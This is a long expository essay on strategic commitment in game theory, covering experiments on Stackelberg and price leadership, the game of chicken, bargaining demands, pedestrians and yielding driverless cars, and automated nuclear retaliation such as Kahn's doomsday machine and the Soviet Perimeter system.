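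An imitator can avoid falling behind any opponent and still earn very little. Its profits and those of the people it played fell over the 40 rounds. The most successful algorithm was fictitious play, which still earned more than 1,000 per round once the game had settled down, even though people exploited it. The imitator gained most when its opponent gave way. Schipper had shown that imitators do better in the long run than players who give best responses, when both sometimes make mistakes. The imitators get the leader's profit without making a commitment.

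People may stop imitating each other when it leaves every firm with low profits. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) ran Cournot markets in which participants did not know how profits depended on output but could see every firm's output and profit. Competition became intense within 50 rounds. After 100 rounds output had begun to fall, and it eventually went well below the Nash level, apparently because participants stopped copying the most profitable firm.

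### Followers who refuse the small share

People produced more when playing against computers than against other people. Dürsch and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which people played a similar game against each other. Average output in that experiment was about 9 per cent below the Nash level. Against computers it was 33 per cent above, or 17 per cent above among participants who played for money in the laboratory. The researchers suggest that people may care about fairness towards other people, expect them to retaliate, or think them harder to manipulate.

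A leader has good reason to fear retaliation. If the leader makes 54 and the follower makes 27 + d instead of 27, the follower's profit falls from 729 to 729 − d², and the leader's from 1,458 to 1,458 − 54d. If d is 3, the follower loses 9 and the leader loses 162, its entire gain from leading. If the follower makes 36, it loses 81 and the leader loses 486. Small deviations cost the follower almost nothing because its profit is nearly flat around its best response.

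Huck, Müller and Normann (2001), in *Stackelberg beats cournot*, studied experimental markets in which one participant chose an output first and another responded. When leaders tried to take full advantage of moving first, followers often punished them by producing more than was most profitable for the followers themselves. Given this behavior, leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the theory prescribes. Huck, Müller and Normann attribute the departures from theory to a dislike of earning less than the other player. They also found that competition was less intense when the same two people stayed paired throughout the experiment.

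Even a mild dislike of this kind can remove the leader's advantage. Suppose that a follower counts each point by which it trails the leader as a loss of α points of its own profit. Its preferred response to a leader's large output q is then

(108 − q)/2 + αq / (2(1 + α))

When α is one-seventh, the leader's best large output is 48. The follower responds with 33, and the leader earns 1,296, exactly what it would have earned without leading. If α is any larger, the leader does best to produce 36. The follower is still choosing its best response, but its payoff includes more than money. A leader who knows only the follower's profits will therefore set its own output too high.

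### When the follower may be misinformed

A firm's information about its rival's output may sometimes be wrong. Bagwell's argument about noisy observation then applies. A follower who is certain that the leader has made 54 will dismiss any other report as an error, so the leader can cut back to 40. If neither firm randomizes, the only stable outcome is the simultaneous one, in which each firm makes 36.

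The reply by van Damme and Hurkens depends on a leader who randomizes. It is easiest to follow in the small game from *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller based the game on a market where each firm chooses between two outputs. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's listed first.

| | Follower makes little | Follower makes more |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes a lot | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
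| Leader makes less | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If both firms choose output at the same time, the leader does better by producing less, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore produces more, and the leader gets a payoff of 3.20. If the leader can visibly commit to high output, it gets 4.80.

Now let the follower's report be wrong with probability ε. In the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens defend, the leader makes a lot with probability 1 − ε and makes less with probability ε. A report that the leader has made less is then equally likely to be true or false, because the leader departs from the plan exactly as often as the report is wrong. The follower gains 1.60 by making little if the report is false and loses 1.60 if it is true, so it is willing to randomize. After a report that the leader has made a lot, it always makes little. After the opposite report, it makes little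 with probability

(1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε)

This probability leaves the leader indifferent between its two outputs. Making less always gains the leader 1.60, but it raises by exactly one half the chance that the follower makes more, which costs the leader 1.60 on average. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the leader makes a lot 99 per cent of the time and earns about 4.78, almost the full value of commitment. The follower has a reason to take the report seriously because the leader occasionally makes less.

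The formula is negative when ε is above one quarter, so this equilibrium requires a report that is right at least three-quarters of the time. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, found the same limit by computer for Bagwell's example. When the report is 99 per cent accurate, that game has three equilibria. The leader never commits in one, rarely commits in another, and nearly always commits in the third. Bagwell and his critics therefore disagree about which equilibrium players will reach.

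Huck and Müller tested this with 142 participants in Berlin. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker and hid it inside an envelope. A numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the outside showed the true choice or the false one, and the follower had to decide before opening the envelope. Each leader met a different follower in every round.

| Chance of a false report | Leaders making a lot, round 1 | Leaders making a lot, round 5 |
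|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With a 10 per cent chance of error, most leaders began much as Bagwell predicted, but they changed their minds with experience. In a further group that played ten rounds at this error rate, the number of leaders choosing a high output rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. This was worthwhile because followers trusted the reports, and when the envelope showed a high output, they gave way in all but 16 of 212 cases. Oddly, leaders committed more reliably with a slightly unreliable report than with a perfect one. Huck and Müller think participants in the simpler game understood it after two rounds, got bored and began trying other choices. They also warn that in markets with many possible outputs, play might settle between the leader's outcome and the simultaneous one.

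Theorists have since extended the defence of commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, allowed any number of leaders and followers and showed that, except for coincidental payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation remains nearly attainable when the noise is small. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, let the follower decide how much to spend on an accurate signal. *The Fragility of Commitment* had found that a small cost of observing the leader destroys the advantage, but Pelosse's model has a mixed-strategy equilibrium that preserves it in full.

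### When the follower earns more than the leader

If firms compete on price instead of output, committing first can still raise a firm's profit, but the firm that follows earns more. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products, such as two brands of coffee. Each firm's unit sales equal 84 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and production costs nothing. A firm's best response to a rival's price p is then (84 + p/2)/2, so each firm wants to charge more when the other does.

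| | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | 56 and 56 | 3,136 and 3,136 |
| One leads, the other follows | 60 and 57 | 3,150 and 3,249 |

The leader commits to a price of 60, knowing that the follower will then raise its own. The follower goes up only to 57 and wins customers from the leader. Both firms earn more than they would if they chose prices at the same time, but the follower gains 113 and the leader only 14. Once the follower has chosen 57, the leader has to resist the temptation to cut its price to about 56, which is the opposite of the temptation a leader in output faces.

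van Damme and Hurkens give a general argument for identical firms in markets of this kind. The leader's price is above the follower's, and the follower could have matched it. Matching would have given the follower the same profit as a leader whose rival charges the leader's price, which is already more than the leader actually earns. Since the follower prefers to undercut, it must earn more still.

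Output leadership and price leadership have opposite effects on the follower because the follower's best response moves in opposite directions. A leader in output gains by making the market worse for its rival, which then cuts its output, while a leader in price gains by making the market better for its rival, which then raises its own price. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) shows that, in a broad class of duopolies between identical firms, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned if both had chosen at the same time. The 729 and the 3,249 are examples of the two possibilities.

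When both firms would rather follow, each has a reason to wait, but if both wait they end up choosing at the same time. Van Damme and Hurkens asked which firm would give in, using a theory of which equilibrium players find less risky when they are unsure what the other will do. The firm with higher costs gains more from following and can hold out longer, so the more efficient firm sets its price first. In their analysis, the more efficient firm therefore leads in both kinds of competition, which is the better role when firms compete on output and the worse one when they compete on price. *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* (2006) adds the exception that a firm with a large enough cost advantage over its rival does better by leading.

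In the laboratory, price leaders gained even less than the theory predicts. Kübler and Müller (2001), in *Simultaneous and sequential price competition in heterogeneous duopoly markets*, found that leaders set higher prices than firms in simultaneous markets, but followers on average did not. Only the followers earned more than in simultaneous markets.

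## The game of chicken and driverless cars that always yield

In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other down the middle of a road, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other gains it. If neither swerves, both may die. The only way to punish a leader who goes straight is therefore to crash, whereas a follower in a market can punish an aggressive leader with little harm to itself. The table lists the first driver's payoff and then the second's, with a crash ten times as bad as losing face.

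| | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| First goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, but nothing in the game tells the drivers which of them should swerve. There is also a mixed equilibrium that treats them alike. If the other driver goes straight with probability s, the expected payoffs are

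swerve: −s

go straight: (1 − s) − 10s = 1 − 11s

These are equal at s = 1/10, so each driver goes straight 10 per cent of the time and expects a payoff of −0.1. They crash in one game out of a hundred.

If one driver visibly commits to going straight, the other has to choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, and swerves. The committed driver gets +1.

### The discarded steering wheel

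The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described the most famous way of making this commitment in *On Escalation* (1965), quoted in the Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?*. Kahn's skilful driver gets into the car drunk, throws whisky bottles out of the window so that everyone can see his condition, and wears glasses too dark to see through. Once the car is going fast, he throws out the steering wheel. Being drunk and unable to see makes him unlikely to react to the other car, and without the wheel he cannot steer away. Kahn added that the other driver must be watching and must not throw out his own wheel at the same time.

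Kahn called this kind of tactic the "rationality of irrationality". In extracts from his books collected by the Hudson Institute, he defined it as gaining an advantage by acting irrationally, or because the other side expects you to. Kahn wrote that you have "a very effective bargaining advantage" if you can convince the other side that one of you must be reasonable and that it won't be you.

Schelling (1980; first published 1960) described a similar contest on a railway in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In 1957 striking workers in Japan had stopped trains by sitting on the tracks. An engineer who stays in the cab is at a disadvantage because he can stop the train faster than the strikers can get off the track. Schelling suggested that he could instead set the throttle to a slow forward speed, climb down where everyone could see him, and walk through the station to catch the train on the other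 side. The strikers would then have to move. The strikers could defeat this tactic by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if they convinced the engineer of this before he left the cab.

A driver can also keep the wheel and reduce his own loss from a crash. In a footnote, Schelling remarks that the right of way may belong to whoever first becomes visibly insured against every consequence of an accident. If the insured driver would lose less than 1 in a crash, going straight is better for him whatever the other driver does. The other driver can't do the same, because no company would now sell him a policy. Taxi drivers have a milder form of this advantage, because other motorists know that taxi drivers don't mind dents and scratches.

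### When both drivers can commit

Suppose that before the race each driver decides whether to throw out the wheel, without seeing what the other has decided. If both do it, they crash. If only one does, that driver gets +1 and the other gets −1. If neither does, they play the mixed equilibrium and each expects −0.1. When the other driver commits with probability c, the expected payoffs are

commit: (1 − c) − 10c = 1 − 11c

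keep the wheel: −c − 0.1(1 − c) = −0.1 − 0.9c

These are equal at c = 11/101, or about 10.9 per cent. Both drivers commit in about 1.2 per cent of games. In another 0.8 per cent, both keep the wheel and then go straight. The crash rate is therefore about 2 per cent, and each driver's expected payoff is about −0.2.

| | Crash rate | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A traffic light picks who goes first | 0 | 0 and 0 |
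| Neither driver can commit | 1% | −0.1 and −0.1 |
| Both drivers can commit | 2% | −0.2 and −0.2 |
| Only one driver can commit | 0 | +1 and −1 |

When one driver swerves, the other gains what the first loses. Between two evenly matched drivers these gains and losses cancel out, so the average payoff depends only on how often they crash. The power to commit helps a driver whose opponent lacks it, but in this game, when both have it, their losses roughly double. If the payoff from a crash is −C instead of −10, the crash rate is 1/C² without commitment and 2/(C² + 1) with it, so it still roughly doubles for any large C.

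The calculation assumes that nothing distinguishes the drivers. If custom determines which one will throw out the wheel, and both know it, that driver wins and nobody crashes. The traffic light in the first row works similarly, but it gives each driver the right of way half the time. Neither has a reason to disobey it, because a driver who sees red expects the other to go straight.

The extra risk builds up if people keep playing. At a crash rate of 1 per cent per game, a crash becomes more likely than not after 69 games, and at 2 per cent, after 35. Kahn, writing about nuclear crises, worried about chicken "being played once too often". In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books in 1965, he warned that governments with incompatible positions may discover only after peace has failed that they can't all stand firm. The Globe and Mail adds that a player with a reputation for refusing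 to swerve must sometimes crash to keep it. A series of easy wins may therefore make the next contest more dangerous, especially if the losers feel humiliated.

### Bargainers who demand too much

Bargainers face the same danger when both sides commit to demands that can't both be met. Schelling describes a union that intends to insist on $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. To commit themselves, its officials persuade the members that the company could easily pay $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. The officials then can't accept less without risking their positions. But if management has also committed itself to $1.60, there will be a strike that neither side wanted. Schelling notes that such commitments are hard to establish, and that neither party can be sure how strong they are.

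Vincent Crawford modeled this uncertainty formally in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Two bargainers decide at the same time whether to commit to a demand, and each learns only afterwards how much they would lose by backing down. They can reach an impasse even though both would gain from a deal. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen extended the idea in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), arguing that bargainers should be expected to make incompatible demands when attempts to commit may fail.

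When two people can each try to commit, both can end up worse off. Suppose they have $100 to divide and will split it equally if neither is committed. Each can try to commit to taking practically all of it, and each attempt succeeds half the time. If you expect the other person to try, their success leaves you with practically nothing whatever you do. If they fail, you get $50 if you didn't try and an average of $75 if you did. Trying is therefore better for you, and by the same reasoning it is better for them. But when both try, there is a one-in-four chance that both succeed and the deal collapses, so each person expects about $37.50 instead of the $50 they would get if neither tried.

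More reliable commitments leave both people worse off. If both try to commit and each attempt succeeds nine times out of ten, 81 per cent of negotiations collapse and each person expects about $9.50. Yet both still have reason to try, because someone who doesn't try while the other does expects only about $5.

The drivers in chicken commit much less often than these bargainers because they have more to lose. A driver loses 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing, which is a strong reason to keep the steering wheel if the other driver might throw theirs away. If a bargainer's opponent demands almost everything, the bargainer gets almost nothing by giving way, and so risks almost nothing by making an equally extreme demand. A more modest demand would give the other side a reason to be cautious.

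### Refusing to look

A commitment influences only people who know about it, so the follower can defend against one by avoiding seeing it. Suppose the second driver puts on a blindfold before the start, and the first driver sees this. The first can still throw out the wheel, but the second won't know and can't respond. If they play the mixed equilibrium, each expects −0.1, which is much better for the second driver than the −1 from having to swerve. The first driver gains nothing by throwing out the wheel, because the blindfolded driver swerves nine times in ten, which brings the first driver +1, and goes straight one time in ten, which brings −10, for an average of −0.1 again.

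Kahn's driver wears dark glasses, which suggest that he may not react to the other car. They also prevent the other driver from frightening him by throwing out a steering wheel first.

The blindfold doesn't guarantee a better result, though. A blindfolded driver who is convinced that the other always goes straight should still swerve. That outcome remains an equilibrium even though the other driver can no longer force it, and a driver with a fearsome enough reputation may still get it.

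Schelling gives several everyday versions of the tactic. When a couple argue by telephone over where to meet for dinner, the wife wins by announcing where she is going and hanging up, which commits her and leaves her husband no way to answer. A firm that hands its unpaid bills to a collection agency doesn't have to listen to its debtors' pleas or threats. The threat "Stop crying or I'll give you something to cry about" can't deter a child who is already crying too loudly to hear it, and Schelling suspects that children sometimes know this.

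Schelling explains the use of outside troops against riots in the same way. Local police live among the rioters and can expect to meet them again, so a crowd can intimidate them without saying much. It is harder to communicate a threat to soldiers from elsewhere, particularly if they speak another language. The soldiers also have to look as if they aren't taking in any threats, so Schelling advises them to keep moving, avoid eye contact and ignore jeers. If the crowd thinks the soldiers understand its threats, it may commit itself to one they never understood and then have to carry it out, harming both sides.

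People don't find this defence obvious. Anders Poulsen and Michael Roos tested it in *Do People Make Strategic Commitments?* (2010), using a bargaining game in which one person demanded a share of a sum of money and another then made their own demand. If the two demands exceeded the total, both people got nothing, the equivalent of a crash. The second person could decide beforehand not to see the first demand. It was better not to look, because someone who saw a large demand could only accept what was left. Participants learned to refuse the information, but only after a good deal of practice.

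### A car that always stops

A pedestrian waiting to cross a street without a signal plays a version of chicken with the driver of an approaching car. Either can give way, each would prefer the other to, and a collision is much worse than a delay. Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* to study what happens when the car has no human driver.

In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian gave way to an ordinary car but stepped out in front of a self-driving car, which gave way. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, he explains that the pedestrian knows a driverless car "will not be drunk or distracted, and that it will follow the law". Kahn's driver had to throw whisky bottles out of the window to raise doubts about his sobriety, but ordinary drivers get some of the same benefit without doing anything, because a pedestrian can't tell which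 of them is drunk or looking at a phone.

In the chicken table, a car that always stops is a player that always swerves. The pedestrian's best response is to go straight, which gives the pedestrian +1 and the car −1. A car that always went straight would get +1 against a pedestrian who knew its policy and valued staying alive. Both cars are equally fixed and predictable, so who yields depends on which action the car always takes.

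The makers can't easily abandon the policy of stopping. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, points out that hitting a pedestrian would create enormous legal problems for them, and that Volvo and Google had already promised to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles. The house buyer in Schelling's example was also bound by a penalty, but his kept him from giving way, whereas the car maker's forces the car to give way. Liability also makes the maker pay for an accident, while the passengers are the ones who wait at the crossing.

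Better technology can weaken the car's position further. According to Maclean's, driverless cars will stop or swerve more quickly and precisely than people do. In Schelling's railway example, the strikers could likewise stay on the tracks because the engineer could stop in time.

A very small chance that the car will keep going is enough to deter a careful pedestrian. By the same calculation as for the two drivers, if being hit is C times as bad as giving way, the pedestrian should step out only if that chance is below 1/C. If C is 10,000, one dangerous driver in 10,000 is enough to keep pedestrians on the kerb, and the other 9,999 drivers benefit. A driverless car that pedestrians trust completely to stop doesn't get this benefit. The dangerous driver also sometimes hits people who misjudge the situation or never see the car.

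Millard-Ball's model suggests that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity, and UC Santa Cruz reports that this could help turn city neighbourhoods into places designed for people on foot. The cars will also make poor progress through urban traffic, which may slow their adoption. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whose time matters more, since the same policy gives the passengers −1 and the pedestrian +1 at a crossing.

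### Do people take advantage?

The prediction requires pedestrians to know how the car will behave and to trust it with their lives. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Dirk Rothenbücher, Jamy Li, David Sirkin and colleagues disguised a driver as an empty car seat, so that the car appeared to be driving itself, and watched how pedestrians reacted when they first met it. Most crossed much as they would have in front of any other car. This is some evidence against an immediate change in behaviour, but the study doesn't test what happens once people have met hundreds of these cars and every one has stopped. In Dürsch and colleagues' market experiment, too, many people profited from exploiting a computer only when they played it again.

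A maker can try to hide which cars will yield. In 2016 Volvo told the *Observer* that it planned to leave its self-driving test cars in London unmarked so that other drivers couldn't spot them and take advantage of them. Other road users then have to treat an unmarked car as if a person might be driving it. Suppose that one human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop, that every driverless car would stop, and that being hit is again 10,000 times as bad as giving way. Pedestrians who can't tell the cars apart should wait as long as people drive more than a tenth of them. Below that share, pedestrians should no longer wait for any car, including those that people still drive.

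Another possibility is to make the car itself less certain to yield. Charles Fox, Fanta Camara, Gustav Markkula and colleagues analysed this in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2018). In their model, sequential chicken, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point in small steps, and at each step both choose to move quickly or slowly. Moving slowly wastes time, and arriving together means a collision. The researchers solve the model backwards from the last step before the paths meet. They work out what both sides would do there and use the resulting value of that position to solve the step before, and so on back to the start.

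When neither side has an advantage, both choose at random at each step, so some chance of a collision remains. A car that always slowed down would remove this chance, but it would also give every pedestrian a reason to keep walking. This result is uncomfortable for engineers because no manufacturer could advertise a car that deliberately hits some pedestrians to deter others.

The penalty could be milder than a collision. In *Space Invaders* (2021), Camara and Fox studied how comfortable people feel with a car at different distances, with the idea that a car could discourage people by coming unpleasantly close. A milder penalty has to be more frequent. If an encounter with a car that keeps moving is only twice as bad for the pedestrian as giving way, the car must keep moving more than half the time. It can do that without hurting anyone, as long as it still stops when the pedestrian does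 not.

A car that moves forward but always stops before touching anyone is bluffing, and a pedestrian who understands its policy can keep walking. The threat works only on people who dislike the close approach itself or aren't sure that the car will stop. That seems to include most people, though perhaps not those who have tested the car several times and seen it stop.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has made its cars more assertive. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that cars once notorious for their caution had begun to set off the instant a light turned green and to push through traffic more aggressively. The company said it wanted them to be "confidently assertive", which it considered necessary on busy streets. Such a change can influence other road users only after they notice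 it. Pedestrians used to cars that yield may take time to revise their expectations, as drivers in Rajasthan did when the police began to vary their checkpoints.

Driverless cars will also meet each other. In a cartoon in Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, one car asks another whether tailgating would make its human occupant take control and pull over. The second car refuses to tell, and the first treats the refusal as an answer and orders it to move aside. The second car calls this a bluff. The second car is vulnerable because its occupant can still give way even if the software can't. A car with no controls for its passengers would be harder to bully like this.

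But a car can also benefit from committing to give way. In Conitzer's parking game, one driver is waiting for a space and can stay put or move aside for a second driver. If the first driver stays put, the payoffs are 3 for the first and 0 for the second. If the first moves aside, the second can steal the space, for payoffs of 0 and 3, or drive past, for 4 and 1. A second driver who could do either would steal the space, so the first stays put and the second gets 0. If the second car is unable to steal spaces and the first driver knows it, the first moves aside, the second drives past, and each gets 1 more.

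## Automated nuclear retaliation

A country that threatens nuclear retaliation would have little reason to carry out the threat once it had been attacked. The drivers in chicken choose while both can still avoid the crash, but a government that has just suffered a nuclear attack can't undo it. Firing back would kill millions of people abroad without saving anyone at home. An enemy who expects the government to reason this way may not believe the threat. One solution is to let a machine decide, and the Soviet Union went at least part of the way towards this during the Cold War.

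### A threat nobody would want to carry out

Suppose that if the victim of a surprise attack does nothing, the attacker gains 1 and the victim loses 100. If the victim retaliates, the attacker loses 100, and the victim loses 1 more because the attacker fires some of the weapons it held back.

| | Attacker's payoff | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without retaliation | +1 | −100 |
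| Attack with retaliation | −100 | −101 |

After an attack, the victim does better by not retaliating. An attacker who expects the victim to do what is best for itself at that point will therefore attack. If the victim could visibly bind itself to retaliate, the attacker would do better not to attack, and neither side would fire.

The attacker doesn't need to be certain of retaliation, just as a pedestrian doesn't need to be certain that a car will keep going before deciding to wait. With these payoffs, a 1 per cent chance that the survivors will want revenge is enough to deter an attack. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that nuclear weapons appear to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's own territory, and the fact that even a small chance of retaliation is enough may explain why.

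Nuclear threats made for other purposes are harder to believe, because the country making them still has everything to lose. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris". Schwartz and Horowitz describe a long dispute over whether such threats ever work against a country that can retaliate. Sceptics point to the Kargil War of 1999. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

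Leaders may also hesitate to order retaliation. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1972 Soviet exercise in which the leadership heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was present recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, trembled when asked to push a button and wanted assurance that this was definitely an exercise.

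### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's best-known way of making such threats believable was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government using it creates a risk it cannot fully control that war will start through an accident, a false alarm or somebody's panic, without claiming that it would choose to start one. The other side can no longer count on a sane government holding back, because the danger doesn't depend only on what the government decides.

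A crisis can create this kind of risk without anyone planning it. As tension rises, both sides put their forces on alert, and an accident becomes more likely. Soviet leaders who understood this had a reason to avoid provoking a crisis, even if they were sure that the United States would never deliberately start a nuclear war. Schelling compared leaders who provoked a crisis without disaster to someone who survives a round of Russian roulette, because they had little reason to feel safer the next time.

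Schelling interpreted the American troops in Europe in the same way. Strategists often called them a trip wire, meaning that an attack on them would set off an all-out war. He thought a better comparison was a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that the daily risk of war grew as the enemy advanced.

A moderate risk of all-out war can be enough to deter an invasion. Suppose the invader gains 1 from invading and each side loses 100 in an all-out war. If the invasion has a 5 per cent chance of leading to all-out war, the invader loses about 4 on average. If he attacks anyway, perhaps because he has lost control of his forces, the defender still has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding all-out war. A defender who had threatened certain war would have to start it or reveal that the threat was a bluff.

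The risk has to be real, though. A government can't simply announce that it was 2 per cent ready for war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. Schelling gave the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other won't believe it. He is more persuasive if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over.

Compelling someone to act is harder than deterring them. To deter, the threatener can wait until the other side moves, but to force a retreat, it often has to begin the punishment and keep it going. As a way to compel, Schelling imagined a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, each time with a known chance of starting a total war. The box runs until the other side complies, and its owner can't switch it off.

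If the daily chance of war is p, and the other side needs d days to comply, the chance that war starts before it has finished is

1 − (1 − p)^d

If the daily chance of war is 1 per cent and withdrawal takes ten days, the chance of war during the withdrawal is 9.6 per cent. With a daily chance of 50 per cent, it is 99.9 per cent, so complying is almost as dangerous as refusing and the other side has hardly any reason to comply. The threat therefore works only if the daily risk is small. Schelling added that the more automatic the mechanism is, the less reason the other side has to hold out in the hope that the side making the threat will back down first.

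Schwartz and Horowitz point out that most real ways of raising the risk are less automatic than the box. A government can put its missiles on high alert, stake its reputation on a public threat or let junior commanders order a launch, but unless a machine fails, someone still has to decide to fire.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn described fully automated retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which *Air Force Magazine* later excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He supposed that for perhaps $10 billion, the United States could build a device thousands of feet underground that could destroy all human life. A computer would monitor hundreds of sensors around the country and set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. Kahn wrote that, apart from coding errors, this would seem to be the ideal deterrent against a direct attack. A Soviet leader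 could not hope that the Americans would lose their nerve, or that the first bombs would kill whoever had to order retaliation.

In a memoir extract published by WTTW, Kahn's former colleague Daniel Ellsberg writes that Kahn thought he could design such a machine and that it could be ready within ten years. It would be relatively cheap because it could stay in its owner's country or in the ocean and would not need to send warheads around the world.

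Kahn used the doomsday machine to expose the weakness of a common view of nuclear war, in which any attack would lead at once to total destruction. He was not proposing that anyone build it. He extended the machine to lesser offences. The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. But the Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and publish its own code. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from having a doomsday machine. The two commitments would be incompatible, as when both drivers in chicken throw out their steering wheels.

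Kahn also thought building the machine would be about the most provocative thing a country could do short of attacking. His main objection was that nobody could control it. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill "too many people" and do so "too automatically". Putting people in charge wouldn't solve the problem, because no government would want to spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals power over all human life.

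Elsewhere, as quoted by the Hudson Institute, Kahn said a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. It is hard to make a deterrent both inexorable and controllable. An enemy who knows the owner can stop the machine may hope that he will, but removing that control would leave the owner unable to correct a mistake.

Kahn expected most decision-makers to prefer a large risk of surprise attack, or even near-surrender, to buying a doomsday machine. He also argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had too much to lose to want one. He worried more about the "Homicide Pact Machine", a system that would automatically destroy only the enemy and leave the enemy to destroy the machine's owner. It had many of the same faults, but policy-makers found it less repugnant because the enemy's weapons, rather than their own, would kill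 them.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built something closer to the homicide pact, a system named Perimeter that many people call Dead Hand. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. American presidents faced a similar danger and gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. As Blair (2014) explains, such delegation was unacceptable in a Soviet political culture of centralized control, so the Soviet Union dug deep command bunkers and automated much of the launch process.

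In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, described the system from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allows the station to act by itself.
2. Electronic devices at the station check whether it has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
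3. If both have happened, the equipment puts together a launch order, including the codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away.
4. Rockets at those sites record the order and launch themselves. They carry radio transmitters and fly over the nuclear missile fields for about 30 minutes, sending the order as they go.
5. The nuclear missiles receive the order and fire without any action by their local crews.

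The Soviet Union tested the later steps on 13 November 1984. The radio station sent an order to a rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket took off and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula in the far east. The two launches were 40 minutes apart.

Accounts differ about how much was left to people. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. But according to a 2009 account on the blog Daily Kos, officers in a bunker had the authority to order a launch once the conditions for it were met. The Soviet Union had drawn up plans for a version without these officers, but decided that leaving the decision to computers was too risky. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise describe a system that transferred authority to a junior official in a protected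 bunker.

Former Soviet officials disagreed about whether the military had deployed an automatic trigger for nuclear retaliation. Burr and Savranskaya report that General Andrian Danilevich told American interviewers the military had explored one but stopped developing it because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several other officials said the military had deployed the trigger and would have switched it on only during a crisis.

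An officer who can refuse to fire weakens the commitment. An American planner would have had to guess whether a junior officer, cut off from Moscow and feeling the ground shake, would destroy another country after his own had probably been destroyed. The officer would have had no more to gain from retaliating than his leaders would, though he might have been more likely to follow orders. He could also have stopped a launch if the sensors were wrong, which was presumably why the designers wanted him there.

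The journalist Nicholas Thompson explained in an interview published by KPBS (2009) that someone in the defence ministry also had to turn Perimeter on first. Until then, the system did not commit the Soviet Union to anything.

### A commitment kept secret

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it when an American commander sends his bombers to attack. The machine cannot deter him because he doesn't know it exists.

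The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret in much the same way. Western satellites monitored the launches in 1984, but *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) says that they seemed unexceptional and people soon forgot them. Blair's description appeared in October 1993, almost two years after the Soviet Union had dissolved. When Thompson told former CIA director James Woolsey about the system, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that" (ABC News, *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). Like the house buyer with a private price limit, the Soviet leaders had accepted the dangers of binding themselves without getting the benefit.

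A secret system could still have been useful to Soviet leaders, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch at the first ambiguous warning. But this insurance changes the owner's behaviour instead of the enemy's. It also didn't remove the temptation to fire early. Blair notes that the Soviet Union also adopted a policy of launching on warning of an attack, before the first bombs had landed.

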